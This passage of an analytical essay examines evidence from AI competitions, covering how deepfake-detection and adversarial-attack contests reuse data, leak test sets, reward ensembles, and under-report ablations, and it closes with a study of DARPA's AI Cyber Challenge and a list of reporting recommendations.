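In Facebook's contest, Selim Seferbekov erased parts of the training faces, an idea that came partly from another competition. The copy of Seferbekov's notes hosted on Ecosyste.ms lists two inspirations, a published method called GridMask and a winning entry from a Kaggle contest on finding defects in steel.

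The runners-up in DFGC 2021's detection track reused Seferbekov's technique of randomly erasing facial features from training images. Their description names the wrong contest as the source but links to Seferbekov's code. There is little evidence of later use, and ShallowReal, which won the NTIRE 2026 deepfake contest, does not list erasing among its training techniques. The reuse shows that another team expected erasing to help, but neither Seferbekov nor the DFGC team published scores with and without it, so how much it helped is unknown.

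### Contest data as training material and benchmarks

HCMUS-Aqua trained its detector for the NTIRE 2026 deepfake contest on 14 collections, including data from earlier contests. Hopf and colleagues list Facebook's contest data, the preview Facebook released earlier, and DeeperForensics-1.0, the training data for a 2020 contest.

Other researchers use contest data as benchmarks. Korgialas and colleagues tested their attack, ARMOR++, mainly on the AADD-2025 images, then checked whether it also worked on Facebook's preview data. They gave confidence intervals for their success rates and used paired tests to compare attacks, which contest reports seldom do.

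Two-sided contests give researchers fakes made by people trying to beat current detectors, and such data would otherwise be hard to get. The organisers of DFGC 2021 obtained permission to share 17 of the 21 sets of fakes from the final round. They planned to release them as an extension of Celeb-DF, the collection on which they had based the contest. Because four sets are missing, the public version is a slightly different test of detectors from the one used in the contest. Peng and colleagues also released the data from DFGC 2022, which came from both participants and organisers.

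The same videos cannot be used both to train a detector and to benchmark it. HCMUS-Aqua trained on Facebook's data, so a high score on those videos would be weak evidence that its detector can handle unfamiliar fakes. As more teams train on a contest's data, the data becomes less useful as a benchmark.

### Do contests give stronger evidence than benchmarks?

In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, D. Sculley and ten colleagues argue that competitions are the most rigorous way to evaluate generative AI. Their argument also applies to detectors built on large pretrained models.

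An ordinary benchmark stays in use for years, so later models may have seen the test items during training. Sculley and colleagues propose treating a test as leaked once anyone has put it online or sent it to a model over the internet. In a contest, all the teams face a new test at about the same time, so no team has had years to train on it. Organisers can also keep the test hidden by running the entries on a computer without network access. Outsiders then cannot repeat the test, but Sculley and colleagues would rather have a trustworthy result than a repeatable one if researchers have to choose.

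They admit that reusing a benchmark has done less harm than they expected. When other researchers tested image classifiers on newly collected pictures, the classifiers ranked in nearly the same order as they had on ImageNet, a benchmark used in thousands of papers. The case for contests therefore rests more on test data leaking into training data than on overfitting from repeated use.

The safest contests use answers or data that do not exist when teams submit. In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins before laboratories had determined them, and the organisers calculated the scores months later. The Konwinski Prize froze entrants' coding models for three months, then tested them on software problems reported in the meantime. A deepfake contest could likewise freeze the detectors and test them on generators released after the deadline. Teams could not then collect training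 images from the test generators, which the leading teams did in NTIRE's contest on AI-generated images.

Contest data can also leak, meaning that it contains unintended clues to the right answers. In a Kaggle contest on searching for alien signals, the organisers added artificial signals to real telescope recordings. They matched the average and spread of the two kinds of data, but their program had calculated the artificial signals at a lower numerical precision, and this tiny difference was enough to tell the two kinds apart. Deepfake contests run the same risk, because the fakes have always passed through a program that the real images may not have. Sculley and colleagues reply that thousands of competing teams find such leaks quickly, which is less reassuring for AADD-2025 because it had 13 teams.

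Another objection is that a deadline shuts out good ideas that take longer to develop. Sculley and colleagues answer that when Kaggle's staff combined the entries to a contest, the result was hardly better than the best entries alone. This suggests that combining existing ideas would add little, but it doesn't show what a team with more time might have invented.

Nearly all the authors work at Kaggle, which runs competitions, so they have an interest in the conclusion. As an example of success outside a contest, they cite a competition on how quickly mRNA vaccines break down, where the winning methods also worked on much longer molecules than those in the contest data. In DFGC, by contrast, a detector's score barely predicted its score on other collections. A new, hidden test protects well against leaks, but it can still be a poor sample of the fakes people meet online.

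### Do prizes reward the wrong work?

Teams trying to win have good reason to combine many models, even if this adds little to understanding. Seferbekov's winning system averaged five copies of the same network, each trained from a different random start. INTSIG, which came second in NTIRE's deepfake contest, also used five models. Such systems need more computation to run, and their success is harder to explain.

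However, smaller systems can still win. ShallowReal beat INTSIG with a single, much smaller model. Organisers who want smaller systems can limit computing power or rank them separately.

Tuning to the score is a harder problem to solve. Team_hymeng chose the letter size that best balanced wrong answers against image similarity, which earned points but revealed little about driving models. Sculley and colleagues reply that organisers have strong reasons to choose good measures. That is true, but organisers can still choose poor ones, and DFGC's had to replace two parts of their score after the first contest. Publishing the parts of a score separately at least lets readers see where a team gained its points.

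### What do the reports leave out?

Teams usually explain their own success. Rerunning the top entries, as NTIRE's organisers did, can confirm the scores but not the teams' explanations.

The reports give little space to failed attempts, so another team could waste weeks repeating them. Seferbekov writes in his notes that "other complex things did not work so well" but does not say what they were. The third-placed detection team in DFGC 2021 dropped two ways of altering training images, AugMix and CutMix, after disappointing results, but gives no scores. AntInternational compared DINOv3 with three other pretrained models before the NTIRE contest and reports only that DINOv3 did best.

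The CVPR 2026 driving contest did better, because its organisers required ablation studies, which are tests with part of a method removed or changed. As a result, some failures are on record with numbers:

- team_tong lost 5.68 points in a local test when it added a technique that mixes a little of a clean image into the attacked one.
- It lost 5.90 points when it split the attack into two stages, possibly because the switch discarded the accumulated momentum.
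- team_hymeng tried adding text to the questions instead of the images and scored 37.84, only about a point more than without any attack.

The requirement did not ensure that every test was informative. JNU_AdvML describes which parts of its attack helped but gives no figures. WZBC_AbeLiuXL added techniques one after another and reported the gain from each, but those gains depend on the order. If two techniques each add 10 points alone but only 12 together, whichever is added first appears to be worth 10 points and the other only 2. Removing either one from the finished attack would lower the score by only 2 points, which would show that each can largely replace the other.

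MIG-COW shows how a team can misjudge its own method. For the contest, the team built its attack on the two released detectors and a third model, a transformer with the same design as one of the hidden detectors. This version scored 2,709 points, exactly the total of second-placed Safe AI, so MIG-COW is probably that entry. After the organisers released their scoring code, the team found that the attack would have scored 2,747 without the third model, beating the 2,740 of the winner, MR-CAS. The third model had recognised only about 70% of the unaltered fakes, and the team suspects this made it a poor guide to the hidden detectors.

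The team's ablation study has a related weakness. One part of MIG-COW combines the direction in which the surrogates agree with a direction more specific to individual models. Without the second direction, the attack's success rate against the third model fell from 93.9% to 89.0%, while its success rate against the released detectors hardly changed. Most of the measured benefit was therefore against a model that the team should have left out. The team did not include the hidden detectors in the study, so it cannot show whether combining the two directions helps an attack transfer.

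If a report describes only the winners, readers also can't tell which methods helped them win, because the losing teams may have used the same ones. The top three detection teams in DFGC 2021 made extra fakes for training, but that can't explain why they won if most of the other 25 teams on the leaderboard did the same.

### What does a full explanation require?

In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency concluded in August 2025, programs had to find and repair security flaws in software without human help. For *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Cen Zhang, Younggi Park and colleagues (2026) studied the final using the code of all seven finalists, the organisers' complete results database and discussions with every team. At least two experts read each team's code, and the researchers relied on the code where it contradicted what the team had told them.

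An analysis of the contest found that reliability accounted for most of the gap in scores. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. The final totals don't show that Trail of Bits and third-placed Theori largely stopped scoring partway through, probably because one very large project filled their disks. They also don't show that Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before the organisers deducted penalties for inaccurate submissions.

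The researchers also ran standard tools on the 63 flaws that counted towards the score. Fuzzing, which feeds a program many varied inputs until something goes wrong, found 34. They concluded that a system that applied such tools reliably could have finished in the top three. Because they had every finalist's results, they could also compare the other teams with the two that had used a form of fuzzing that steers towards chosen parts of the code. In the tasks about recent code changes, those two teams found no flaws that all the others had missed.

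Even with all this material, the researchers often could not tell whether a system had failed because its method was weak or because it had crashed. The organisers had designed the logs for monitoring and scoring, and teams chose which records to upload. Moving all seven systems to one platform would have cost too much, so the researchers did not test them with parts removed. Some of the researchers were organisers or members of the winning team, so the study is not fully independent. The researchers sent their descriptions of the systems to all seven teams, and three teams confirmed them.

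Image contests should be easier to analyse, since a detector usually gives one score per image and organisers often have the code already. A useful report would publish:

1. Every team's result on every test item, so that readers can run paired tests and see which fakes or attacks caused trouble.
2. The separate parts of each score, including the results for each hidden model.
3. The code and trained models that all the finalists submitted, including those who did badly.
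4. Tests on the hidden data with each main component removed in turn, repeated to show how much the results vary by chance.
5. Failed attempts, with their scores.
6. The result of a simple baseline that the organisers ran themselves, and a record of any crashes.
7. The scoring code, as AADD-2025's organisers released, with either the test data or a way to run new entries on data that must stay private.

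Once a contest publishes its test data, the next contest needs new data. One compromise is to release half the data and keep the rest private, as FACTS Grounding, a benchmark for language models, does. If a later model does much better on the public half, it may have trained on those items.
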